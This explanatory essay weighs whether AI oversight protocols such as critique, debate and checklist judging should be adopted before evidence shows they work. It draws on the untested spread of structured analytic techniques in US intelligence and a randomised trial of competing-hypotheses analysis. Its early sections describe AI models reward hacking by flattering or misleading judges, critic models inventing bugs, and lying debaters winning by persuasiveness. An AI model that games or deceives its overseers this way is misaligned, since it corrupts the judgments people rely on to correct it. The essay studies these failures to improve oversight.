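# Should AI oversight protocols be adopted before evidence shows they improve judgment?

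## The question and the ideas it needs

An oversight protocol is a set procedure by which a person or a model, called the judge, evaluates the output of an AI system. The judge might be an engineer deciding whether to accept a program that a model wrote, or a small model scoring a larger one's answers during training. Several protocols seem sensible in theory. A second model may point out flaws before the judge decides, two models may debate in front of the judge, or the judge may work through a list of questions. Laboratories deciding whether to use a protocol, and regulators deciding whether to require one, typically have a good explanation of why it should help but no proof that it makes verdicts more accurate.

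Researchers call the wider problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires scalable oversight. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading laboratory has been documented using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Whether that is right depends on what counts as a protocol. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that already checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI, and a model that points out flaws for an engineer to act on is an oversight protocol in any ordinary sense. Debate is further from daily use. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares debate with two other methods of supervision and calls it premature to rank the three for AI agents in production.

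### Why the judge needs help

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that an AI agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or work outside the reviewer's expertise. Adding reviewers could in principle make up for the lack of time, but it does little for the lack of expertise if nobody on the staff understands the output well enough to judge it.

The usual way of training models from human ratings relies on people generally being able to assess an answer faster and more easily than they can write one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, expect this advantage to run out as models reach a point where even seasoned experts cannot reliably tell good output from bad. When a judge's verdict serves as the reward in training, the model learns whatever earns a favourable verdict, including ways to exploit the judge's systematic errors. Such exploitation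 is called reward hacking, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among its results.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting position as a dependency trap. People want AI systems to extend their abilities in fields where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but they need sound judgment in those fields to know whether to trust the systems. People hope oversight protocols offer a way out, because a judge who could not have produced an answer may still be able to follow a demonstration that it is wrong. The protocols differ in who supplies the demonstration.

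### Critique, debate and checklist prompting

One small programming task can illustrate all three. McAleese and colleagues use it as an example for their own system. A user asks for a function that takes a file path and opens the file only if it is inside a directory called "/safedir". The model's program works out the full path and checks whether it begins with "/safedir". This looks right, since the program opens "/safedir/report.txt" and refuses "/etc/passwd", but it also opens "/safedir_old/passwords.txt", which is in a different directory whose name starts with the same characters. The judge, who has to say whether the program is correct, should say that it isn't.

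In critique, a model points out flaws in an answer before the judge rules. The critic that McAleese and colleagues trained receives the question and the answer and comments on passages it quotes from the answer. In this program, it flags the "begins with" check because a user could get round it with a similarly named directory or a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location). It recommends a function that compares paths directory by directory. The judge still has to check this advice, because the recommended function handles the similar name but does not follow links, so an engineer who did nothing else would leave the program open to the symbolic link.

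In debate, two AI models argue against each other before a judge. Kenton and colleagues use a version in which a generator writes the solution, a critic argues that it is wrong, and a weaker model decides. They sample the judge's verdict eight times. If six of the eight favour the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25, so one gains only what the other loses. The critic therefore has an incentive to find the most damaging objection, and in a longer version the generator has an incentive to rebut it. Here the critic would name "/safedir_old/passwords.txt". The generator might reply that the program works out the full path first, which prevents the common trick of using ".." to leave a directory. That is true but does not answer the objection. A judge who knows little about file systems can still settle the matter by checking that the critic's path begins with the eight characters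 "/safedir".

That last step matters most. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes between a judge who treats the critic's objection as a claim to verify and one who treats it as testimony to summarise. The file name is valuable because the judge can try it. The paper's version of debate also lets the critic agree with the answer, whereas some other versions require each debater to defend an assigned side. Every version depends on truthful arguments having a systematic advantage in persuading the judge, an assumption that Recchia and colleagues spell out.

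Checklist prompting means giving a model or a judge a list of points to go through before it answers or gives a verdict. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) defines a checklist as a set of yes/no questions about a text, and the score is the share of questions answered yes. It also allows each question a weight between 0 and 100, in which case the score is the weight of the yes answers divided by the total weight. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025), the judging model marks each item yes, no or not applicable, then gives its own overall verdict.

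Suppose the list for the file program has four items: whether the function returns a file, whether it works out the full path, whether it checks the path before opening anything, and whether it refuses a directory whose name merely begins with "/safedir". The program passes the first three and fails the last, so with equal weights it scores 0.75 despite having a security hole. With weights of 20 on each of the first three items and 100 on the last, it scores 60/160, or 0.375. If whoever wrote the list had not thought of the fourth item, the program would score 1. A fixed list covers only the faults its writer thought of, whereas a critic or a debater can raise an objection that nobody foresaw.

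### The precedent in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts have long used procedures of this kind, called structured analytic techniques. These are step-by-step methods that make an analyst's reasoning explicit to reduce bias. Like the case for oversight protocols, the case for these techniques starts from the weaknesses of whoever is judging. The CIA's manual of the techniques, *A Tradecraft Primer*, lists the inherent limits of the human mind, incomplete and ambiguous information, and adversaries who often conceal their intentions.

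Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report for the research organisation RAND, name the most common ones. Three give the flavour:

- In a key assumptions check, analysts write down the assumptions behind a judgment and question each of them.
- Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) scores each hypothesis by the evidence against it.
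- Indicators are observable events that analysts list in advance and review periodically for signs of change.

The analysts' techniques are fairly similar to AI oversight protocols. A key assumptions check resembles a checklist, and the techniques that Artner and colleagues class as contrarian, because they challenge current thinking, do a job similar to that of a critic or an opposing debater. The AI case is harder in one respect, because a model in training can make many thousands of attempts and receive a score after each, while a foreign government that may deceive an analyst has no such opportunity. But AI protocols are easier to test. A laboratory can assemble hundreds of programs or mathematics problems with known answers and measure how often its judges get them right, which analysts of foreign governments' intentions can seldom do. The record of human analysts is therefore a better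 guide to how a plausible method can disappoint than to how often an AI protocol will.

### Face validity

A method has face validity if it appears to do what its designers want it to do. Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote a standard handbook of structured techniques, appealed to this idea. Artner and colleagues quote them as saying that a technique has face validity if its design addresses a proven problem in human thinking and it appears to succeed. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, most structured techniques were adopted because of their face validity and the belief that an imperfect technique must be better than nothing.

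Face validity has some value, since a protocol with no believable account of how it helps would hardly be worth testing. But such accounts usually describe the case the designer had in mind. In the account for critique, the judge overlooks a flaw, the critic points it out, and the judge corrects the verdict. Each step is believable, but the account covers only faulty programs. The critic also comments on correct programs, where any flaw it reports is trivial or imaginary. Whether critique improves verdicts overall depends on its effects on both groups, and inspecting the procedure cannot show how those effects balance.

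### Process measures and outcome measures

An outcome measure records whether a judgment was right, while a process measure records how the judge reached it, such as which steps the judge followed or how many flaws the judge listed. Medicine has used this distinction for decades. Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues (2021), in *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators*, give the example of surgery, where giving antibiotics according to protocol is a process and the absence of a wound infection is an outcome. Patients care about the infection, but hospitals report mostly on processes because the data are often already in the medical records, the comparison doesn't need elaborate adjustment for how ill the patients were, and managers can see from a poor figure what to fix.

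Salampessy and colleagues explain that a process measure can stand in for an outcome if research has established the link between the two. They distinguish indicators with scientific evidence for that link from those with only face validity. They also warn that a link found at one level may not hold at another. A drug can protect individual patients even if the hospitals that give it most often don't have the fewest infections, because hospitals differ in many other ways. Similarly, critique might help an engineer with a given program even if the teams that use critique most don't produce the fewest faults.

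The measures that Trębacz and colleagues report for OpenAI's code reviewer mix the two kinds. They count how often a programmer changes the code after a comment from the reviewer, which is a process measure. They also count how many of the reactions to its comments are positive, which measures approval and is closer to face validity than to accuracy. Finally, they look at whether accepted changes later need bug fixes. This is an outcome measure, but it also depends on the difficulty of the work and the skill of the programmers.

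Outcome measures need a known right answer. Kenton and colleagues test debate on mathematics because they can check the final answers, but they point out that a developer who had such answers would use them for training instead of relying on a judge. Protocols matter most for tasks with no answer key, such as open-ended research or summarizing very long documents. Direct proof of accuracy is therefore easiest to obtain where a protocol is least necessary, and anyone who adopts one for the harder tasks has to extrapolate from evidence on tasks with known answers.

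### Three ways for a judgment aid to fail

A judgment aid can waste effort by having no effect, but it can also do harm or give the judge false confidence, so an imperfect aid is not necessarily better than none. The table illustrates each outcome with invented figures for a judge who rules on 100 programs, 60 sound and 40 faulty.

| | Sound programs approved | Faulty programs rejected | Right verdicts | Judge's stated confidence |
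|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 54 | 20 | 74 | 74% |
| With critique, no effect | 44 | 30 | 74 | 74% |
| With critique, harm | 42 | 24 | 66 | 66% |
| With critique, false confidence | 54 | 20 | 74 | 90% |

An aid may have no effect because the judge ignores it or applies it without thought. Artner and colleagues think structured techniques are unlikely to help once they turn into box-checking. An aid can also change the judge's verdicts without making more of them correct. In the second row, critique helps the judge catch ten more faulty programs but also leads the judge to reject ten more sound ones, so the number of correct verdicts stays at 74. Anyone who counted only the faults caught would report a success. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful each error is. Elasky and colleagues argue that approving a wrong answer is more harmful in training, because it teaches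 the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

In the third row, critique still catches more faults than the judge does alone, but it also leads the judge to reject twelve sound programs, and accuracy falls to 66. One cause is invented flaws. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that a critic may report bugs that do not exist and so lead people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Debate can also expose a judge to lies that a judge working alone would not hear, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that a lying model can win by being more convincing than the truthful one.

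False confidence changes how much people rely on verdicts without changing the verdicts themselves. Recchia and colleagues point to two tendencies that encourage it. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to signs that it is not. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief. A judge who expects the model to be competent is prone to both, and may become more confident in a wrong answer after a critique or a search for evidence. Trębacz and colleagues similarly warn that programmers could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Suppose a laboratory sends a program to a second reviewer whenever the judge's confidence is below 80 per cent. The judge in the first row, at 74 per cent, triggers a second review every time, but the judge in the last row never does,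 so 20 faulty programs go into use.

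## How intelligence agencies adopted structured techniques before testing them

Structured analytic techniques owe much to Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst. He became interested in the subject through the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB defector whom some in American intelligence took for a Soviet plant. Heuer concluded that they had not looked hard enough for other explanations of the events that seemed to incriminate Nosenko. Drawing on psychological research into bias, he and others improvised methods that analysts could apply to their own thinking, including Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Heuer had read widely in psychology but had no training in research methods, and he ran no experiments to test whether ACH improved judgment. Analysts were not required to use the methods.

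That changed after two failures. The agencies did not foresee the attacks of September 2001, and in October 2002, a few months before the United States invaded Iraq, they wrongly judged that it had weapons of mass destruction. Several inquiries put most of the blame on the agencies. Some scholars disagreed, as Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman recount in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*. The political scientist Amy Zegart, for example, held presidents, legislators and a fragmented bureaucracy responsible. If she is right, better reasoning by analysts would not have helped much. Congress nevertheless acted on the inquiries' conclusions.

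### What the law and the directive require

Section 1019 of the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which deals with the quality of analysis, does not list any specific structured technique among its duties. Commentators nevertheless often say that Congress made the techniques compulsory, and Stephen Coulthart, who studied their use for his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, writes that the Act mandates them. Under section 1019, the Director of National Intelligence must make someone responsible for ensuring that finished reports are timely, objective and independent of politics, and that they "employ the standards of proper analytic tradecraft" (U.S. Code, *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*). Reviews of those reports should cover, among other things, whether they express uncertainty properly and offer alternative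 analyses "where appropriate". Section 1017 deals separately with alternative analysis, so Congress clearly wanted agencies to challenge their own conclusions, but an analyst could meet the duties in section 1019 by setting out a rival explanation in ordinary prose.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, requires analysts to "employ reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". This wording leaves the choice of method open, although Marcoci and colleagues, like most readers, take it as insisting on structured techniques. It also calls for techniques that do mitigate bias, so an agency that took it literally would have had to find out which ones do.

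In 2009 the US government published *A Tradecraft Primer*, its manual of twelve techniques. The manual says ACH "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data, but cites no evidence for this. Training also expanded. A senior officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Artner and colleagues that it was teaching four key techniques to every new analyst. Marine Corps Intelligence worked with RAND on a set of 28 structured methods for the battlefield. Britain made similar reforms after its own inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq, and its defence ministry recommended ACH in a 2013 handbook. David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock think the techniques spread because influential people in the most powerful organisation endorsed them and nobody wanted to fall behind.

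Heuer himself observed in 2009 that no part of the US intelligence community had the authority or the money to test the techniques systematically. In 2014, Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and methods specialists and found that none of their agencies routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. The few relevant experiments, one from as early as 2000, had given mixed results.

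### Plausibility, approval and use

Without routine measurement, supporters justified the techniques on other grounds. Heuer and Pherson argued from face validity, with some support from psychologists' findings that people are prone to bias. But a bias that is common in general may be absent or reversed in a particular group. Mandel and Tetlock point out that training warns analysts about overconfidence, although studies of real strategic forecasts had found analysts underconfident. If analysts give a probability of 70 per cent to events that happen 85 per cent of the time, a technique that lowers their estimate to 60 per cent, as its designer intended, makes their forecasts worse.

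A technique can also introduce errors. Marcoci and colleagues cite an argument by Welton Chang and others that breaking one complex judgment into many simple ones creates more opportunities for mistakes, which can accumulate.

The approval of practitioners is slightly better evidence, because they have at least used the techniques. Artner and colleagues infer from the time and money agencies had invested that the agencies' experience was generally positive, and they heard that some regional offices used the techniques on hard problems with good results. An analyst can tell whether a technique is workable and whether it prompted a new idea, but has much more difficulty telling whether it improved the final judgment. The analyst never sees the judgment they would have reached without the technique, and may wait years to learn what was true. The spending is even weaker evidence, because agencies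 had a directive to satisfy. Approval was also far from universal, as nearly everyone interviewed said that many analysts found the techniques too time-consuming.

Analysts also used the techniques less widely than the official enthusiasm suggests. Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one agency, and one in three reported never using them. Analysts were more likely to use the techniques if they had received training or thought them valuable. He found no significant link between use and time pressure, despite the complaints that Artner and colleagues heard. Popularity of this sort mainly reflects who has been trained. It would be reasonable evidence of effectiveness only if analysts found out which of their judgments were wrong and dropped the methods that had led to them.

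### Broader coverage in RAND's pilot review

Artner and colleagues also reviewed 63 written analyses and found signs of a structured technique in 18: 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 4 of 14 products of the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, and 8 of 20 papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Some analysts may have brainstormed or checked assumptions without mentioning it, but the reviewers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, which usually described their research methods.

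Papers that used a technique generally considered a wider range of outcomes and implications than those that did not, which tended to assume that current trends would continue and to offer a single forecast. One structured paper took four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment, weighed the evidence for and against each, and examined what would follow if that assumption were false. A policymaker who has read such a paper is probably better prepared for a surprise.

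Covering more outcomes does not mean that a paper's main judgment is more likely to be right. The most common technique in the sample was the alternative scenario, and an analyst who follows instructions to write several scenarios will naturally cover several outcomes. Breadth is therefore a process measure here, and it comes close to measuring whether the analyst carried out the technique.

Considering more scenarios can make an analyst's forecasts more or less accurate. Suppose the status quo holds in 80 of 100 similar countries. One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the status quo held and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An analyst who is certain that the status quo will hold in every country averages 0.20. Writing scenarios might lead the analyst to lower the probability to 80 per cent, which improves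 the average to 0.16. But the same scenarios could be so vivid that the analyst drops to 50 per cent, which worsens the average to 0.25.

Artner and colleagues did not examine accuracy. They presented the review as a demonstration of method and described its sample as too small for general conclusions. The comparison is also weak because authors chose whether to use a technique, and those who did were all writing about uncertain future developments, where alternatives come naturally. The subject or the author might explain the breadth just as well as the technique does.

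### Quality scores

The Director's office grades a sample of each agency's reports against the standards in Directive 203. *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop 2024) says there are now nine standards, covering matters such as sources, uncertainty, alternatives and logic, and that evaluators grade reports on each using a four-point scale. It also says the scores have improved steadily. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the drafting of the directive, told a 2008 conference that data on thousands of reports made it clear that "in aggregate, we're getting better".

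Marcoci and colleagues identified three conditions that must hold for this to mean better intelligence: different raters must apply the standards consistently, the standards must capture good reasoning, and good reasoning must produce more accurate judgments. They tested the first two with a slightly simplified version of the official scale.

In their first experiment, 41 postgraduate students scored 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, with three students scoring each report. Their only training was half an hour to study the scale. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which normally runs from 0 to 1 and is high when scores differ because of the reports rather than the raters. Agreement was 0.29, which is conventionally considered poor. The scores also correlated weakly, at 0.29, with ratings from people who knew the problems well. In the second experiment,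 36 other students first practised in groups of two or three by agreeing on scores for a sample report. Agreement and the correlation with the expert ratings both rose to 0.61.

Marcoci and colleagues consider this cautiously good news for the directive, but the improvement is uncertain. Only ten reports in the second experiment had three raters, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for agreement runs from −0.10 to 0.89. The students who scored the same report had also practised together, so they may have agreed partly because they had come to read the scale the same way. A larger follow-up with 15 raters and 64 reports gave firmer figures of 0.37 for a single rater and 0.61 for the average of three. Official practice is closer to the three-rater average, since two evaluators score each report independently and discuss their scores before a third checks them.

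Reliable scores could still fail to show whether a report's judgments were accurate. One of the nine standards is that a report "makes accurate judgments and assessments", but on the scoring sheet that Marcoci and colleagues used, the rater marks the judgments as unclear, conditioned or unconditioned. This grades how plainly the author commits to a judgment, and nobody compares the judgment with events. Artner and colleagues confirm that the official evaluations do not try to assess accuracy. Another standard gives credit for analysing alternatives, so just running a scenario exercise can raise a report's score.

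Everything therefore depends on the third condition, the link between good reasoning and accuracy, which Marcoci and colleagues left for later work. They quote Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who call reliance on this link a "massive institutional bet". The historian Richard Immerman has mentioned a small set of studies in which outstanding tradecraft was associated with accuracy, but Marcoci and colleagues had no access to them. Even if the link holds, rising scores would be weak evidence that structured techniques help, because the evaluators do not record which reports used them.

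### A rating of the research

Coulthart made the most systematic attempt to find out which techniques research supports. In a 2017 review, he searched for studies of the twelve techniques in the *Primer*. According to Marcoci and colleagues, he found 45 studies, which covered only six of the techniques, and credible research on only three. In his dissertation, he names ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy as the three with moderate to strong support. In the review, he described ACH as effective and its evidence base as highly credible.

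Mandel and two colleagues called that conclusion unwarranted. They argued that studies of ACH had small samples and that some had no control group or an unsuitable one. Almost none measured the accuracy of judgments. Most looked at whether ACH reduced confirmation bias. In one of the better-known experiments, it did so for people without intelligence experience but not for analysts.

The objection is persuasive, because studies can be credible on the question they address without testing accuracy. Coulthart's other findings are also hard to reconcile with his rating. He concluded that weighing evidence appears to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, the central idea of ACH, and that groups are less creative when they work face to face, as people usually do when brainstorming. His review does establish that half the techniques in the government's manual had no research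 behind them that he could find.

### Heuer's reply to calls for testing

Critics had long been asking for experiments. Mandel lists several, including Steven Rieber and Neil Thomason, who proposed a national institute for analytic methods. In August 2010, members of an association of intelligence educators suggested in an online discussion that somebody test ACH, and Heuer replied.

He asked whether common sense was not enough to show that assessing which evidence is inconsistent with a hypothesis will generally improve analysis, and that starting from a set of hypotheses will, on average, work better than listing the pros and cons of one. He doubted that a good experiment was feasible. If a test did not replicate exactly how analysts use ACH, he wrote, he would be inclined to ignore it and "stick with my common sense judgment".

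Mandel and Tetlock answered that most good ideas fail when people test them. Mandel had used the term "goodness heuristic" for the habit of acting on an idea because it seems good on inspection. The mistake is to assume that nearly all ideas that pass inspection will work. Suppose 25 of every 100 proposed techniques improve accuracy, and experts approve 90 per cent of the ones that work but also 60 per cent of the ones that don't. They will approve about 23 useful techniques and 45 useless ones. Inspection has therefore raised the chance that a technique works from one in four to one in three, which is not nearly enough to justify skipping the test.

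Heuer's second claim also depends on a doubtful comparison. Considering several hypotheses may well be better than considering one, but analysts can consider several without ACH. Mandel and Tetlock object to the assumption that unaided judgment must be intuitive and flawed. They add that a structured procedure could disrupt sound reasoning or give analysts unearned confidence in the result.

His demand for exact replication is harder to dismiss, because a laboratory exercise can miss something that matters in an office. But he applied it only to experiments. He did not hold the everyday experience that supported ACH to a similar standard, although it had no comparison group at all. A later randomised trial showed that it was feasible to test the technique with working analysts. Those who had trained in ACH and used it gave less coherent probabilities than those who had not.

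### What the defenders get right

Realistic tests are still difficult. Someone has to know the right answer, and Artner and colleagues warn that analysts who make easy calls can get better simple accuracy scores than those who take on questions with thin or contradictory evidence. Most experiments have also studied individuals, although many of the techniques are meant to help groups. These problems limit what one experiment can show, but they do not rule out testing. Artner and colleagues suggest using past factual questions that later evidence resolved, such as the properties of a foreign weapon that has since appeared in battle. They also propose experiments that compare groups of analysts with and without a technique.

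Defenders can reasonably add that prediction is only part of intelligence work. Scenarios may be worth writing because they prepare a government for several futures, even if they don't improve anyone's predictions. A fair test would then measure whether scenarios help officials respond better to surprises.

The strongest defence of structured techniques is that they leave a written record of the reasoning. If an analyst lists the assumptions behind a judgment, a reader who rejects one of them can work out what follows, and a colleague can find the step where the reasoning went wrong. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that military commanders can judge how robust an estimate is when they can see its assumptions, its indicators and the alternatives the analysts considered. An organisation could value such a record even if the techniques did not make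 the first draft of a judgment more accurate.

The record's usefulness depends on whether it shows the reasoning that produced the judgment. Artner and colleagues found that most of the scenario papers in one of their samples did not explain how the scenarios were developed. A neat matrix could also reassure readers without helping them find mistakes. An agency could test whether the record helps reviewers find mistakes more easily than it could test forecasts. It could plant known errors in reports and compare how many of them reviewers catch with and without the record.

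### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The official text of the 2004 act, updated to December 2025, still contains the sections on alternative analysis and analytic integrity. As of 2024, according to Bishop, the Director's office was still grading reports and publishing the best examples each year, and it had distributed tens of thousands of laminated cards listing the standards. Bishop regards the standards as necessary but not sufficient for good analysis and wants agencies to share more of what works. His main example is a checklist that editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency use to label each correction by the standard it serves. The editors believe this could lead analysts to follow the standards more closely, which is again a process measure.

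The US intelligence research agency, IARPA, funded the experiments by Marcoci and colleagues as part of a programme on reasoning in groups. But the intelligence community did not fund a continuation of RAND's pilot review.

Current debate is more about updating the standards than testing them. The Cipher Brief's recent opinion piece *Case for analytic tradecraft reform* warns that tradecraft could become a "performative" bureaucratic exercise. It recommends extending the standards to AI tools, so that analysts would document the data, prompts and choice of model behind a conclusion. It also suggests using AI to test competing hypotheses on a scale that used to take too much work, but offers no evidence that this would make assessments more accurate.

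## What a randomised trial of competing-hypotheses analysis found

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports an experiment on ACH that Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami ran with 50 British intelligence analysts, although Heuer doubted that anyone could run a good one. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines what the same analysts wrote while they worked. Both papers describe the same experiment, so their agreement is not a replication.

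The analysts who used ACH were much better than the others at telling which evidence was useful, but their final answers were no more accurate. The method's arithmetic partly explains this.

### The eight steps

Heuer's own chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, presents ACH as a "surprisingly effective, proven process" of eight steps. Dhami and colleagues reprint the instructions that the analysts in the trial received, which run roughly as follows:

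1. Identify all the possible hypotheses, making sure that no two can be true together.
2. List the important evidence, including assumptions and the absence of things one would expect to see.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one row at a time and rate how consistent that item is with each hypothesis.
4. Delete the rows that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart, and reconsider the hypotheses.
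5. Add up the inconsistent ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is tentatively the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses.
8. List future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

Analysts commonly rate each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), but at step 5 they count only the negative ratings. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks first, although four of the five items strongly support A and almost nothing supports B.

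The rule is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues suspect that it also draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Intelligence questions are usually about particular cases, such as whether a country is building a nuclear weapon, and a single contrary report seldom settles them, so evidence for a hypothesis matters as much as evidence against it.

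Another weakness is that analysts who agree about the evidence can reach opposite conclusions, because the method does not define "consistent" or say how strong a conflict must be to be rated −2. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. All three give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. The first analyst uses −2 freely and gives B a total of −6, which puts A ahead. The second gives B two ratings of −2 and one of −1, so the hypotheses tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases and gives B a total of −3, which puts B ahead. Mandel and colleagues, who devised this example, accidentally swap the first and third results, but the error does not affect their argument.

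### The trial's problem, worked through

The analysts read about an invented region, Zuma, with four tribes: Acanda (5 per cent of the population), Bango (20 per cent), Conda (30 per cent) and Dengo (45 per cent). In the scenario, a government had captured a randomly chosen inhabitant and given him a truth serum that made his answers reliable. The analysts had to judge his tribe from twelve characteristics, such as his age and languages, and they knew how common each one was in each tribe.

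Bayes' rule gives the right answer. For each tribe, the calculation multiplies its share of the population (the base rate) by the probability that a member would match the captive on each cue. Each of the four results is then divided by their sum to give a probability. This treats the cues as independent within each tribe, which the problem does not state, but Dhami and colleagues found no sign that any analyst had considered links between them.

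The table shows the probability that a member of each tribe would match the captive on each cue. The ratings in brackets show one way to apply ACH, with −2 where the probability is 0.10, −1 where it is 0.25, and nothing otherwise. ACH does not prescribe this coding, and the analysts chose their own ratings.

| Cue, and whether it is true of the captive | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
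| Under 40: yes | 0.10 (−2) | 0.10 (−2) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Uses social media: yes | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 (−1) | 0.50 |
| Speaks Zebin: yes | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 (−1) |
| Employed: yes | 0.25 (−1) | 0.25 (−1) | 0.10 (−2) | 0.10 (−2) |
| Practises a religion: no | 0.10 (−2) | 0.10 (−2) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| From a large family: no | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 (−1) | 0.50 |
| Educated to age 16: no | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 (−1) |
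| High socio-economic status: no | 0.25 (−1) | 0.25 (−1) | 0.10 (−2) | 0.10 (−2) |
| Speaks Zimban: yes | 0.75 | 0.25 (−1) | 0.75 | 0.25 (−1) |
| Has a political affiliation: no | 0.25 (−1) | 0.75 | 0.25 (−1) | 0.75 |
| Wears traditional clothing: yes | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Fair-skinned: no | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **ACH score, all cues** | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| **ACH score without employment and status** | −5 | −5 | −3 | −3 |
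| **Bayes' rule, with base rates** | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |

With all twelve cues, the four tribes tie at −7. At step 4, an analyst might notice that two cues, employment and socio-economic status, count against every tribe. Deleting them leaves Conda and Dengo tied for first at −3. These are the two most likely tribes, but the deleted cues were informative, because a member of Acanda or Bango is two and a half times as likely as a member of Conda or Dengo to match the captive on each. Dropping them from the Bayesian calculation as well raises the combined probability of Conda and Dengo from 77 to 95 per cent, which is far too high.

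The scores also cannot separate Conda from Dengo. Most of the cues that distinguish these two tribes cancel out. For example, social media use favours Dengo by two to one, and speaking Zebin favours Conda by the same margin. Only clothing and skin colour could break the tie, and each favours Conda by 0.60 to 0.40. Neither probability is low enough to get a negative rating under this coding, so these two cues do not affect the scores.

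The procedure also has no step for base rates. Without them, Bayes' rule would give Acanda a probability of 36 per cent and Conda 33 per cent, because the cues fit Acanda slightly better. With base rates included, Acanda becomes the least likely tribe, only because so few people in Zuma belong to it. An analyst who weighed all twelve cues perfectly but ignored base rates could therefore still name the wrong tribe.

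### How the trial compared the two groups

The 50 analysts had enrolled in a training course at a British intelligence organisation. On average, they were 28 years old and had 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of them to take the half-day ACH lesson before the experiment and to use the method on the problem. The other 25, the control group, took the lesson afterwards. Everyone worked alone, with pen and paper.

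The control analysts could use any approach, but they were told to consider the likelihood of every hypothesis, name the most informative evidence, and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. The trial therefore compared ACH with sensible instructions to consider every option, rather than with careless intuition. This is the right comparison for an agency that wants to know what the matrix and scoring add. Sixteen of the control analysts drew a matrix unprompted.

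Afterwards, all the analysts gave the probability that the captive belonged to each tribe, and then the probability that the captive was hostile (Acanda or Conda) or friendly (Bango or Dengo). They also rated how useful each cue had been.

| Result | ACH | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four tribes' probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Rank correlation with the right answer | 0.29 | 0.24 |
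| Chose Conda as most likely | 36% (9 of 25) | 33% (8 of 24) |
| Ranked two or more tribes equal | 80% (20 of 25) | 19% (3 of 16) |
| Used the base rates | 12% (3 of 25) | 52% (13 of 25) |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of cues | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Some rows have fewer than 25 control analysts because one gave no written conclusion and others did not write one for all four tribes.

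### Accuracy

Mean absolute error is the average distance between an analyst's probabilities and the correct ones. An analyst who answered 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent would be off by 2, 5, 16 and 9 percentage points, which average to 8 points, a mean absolute error of 0.08.

Both groups did badly. Giving each tribe 25 per cent would have produced an error of about 0.13, and copying out the base rates would have produced about 0.10. The analysts did better than random numbers, which had an average error of 0.33.

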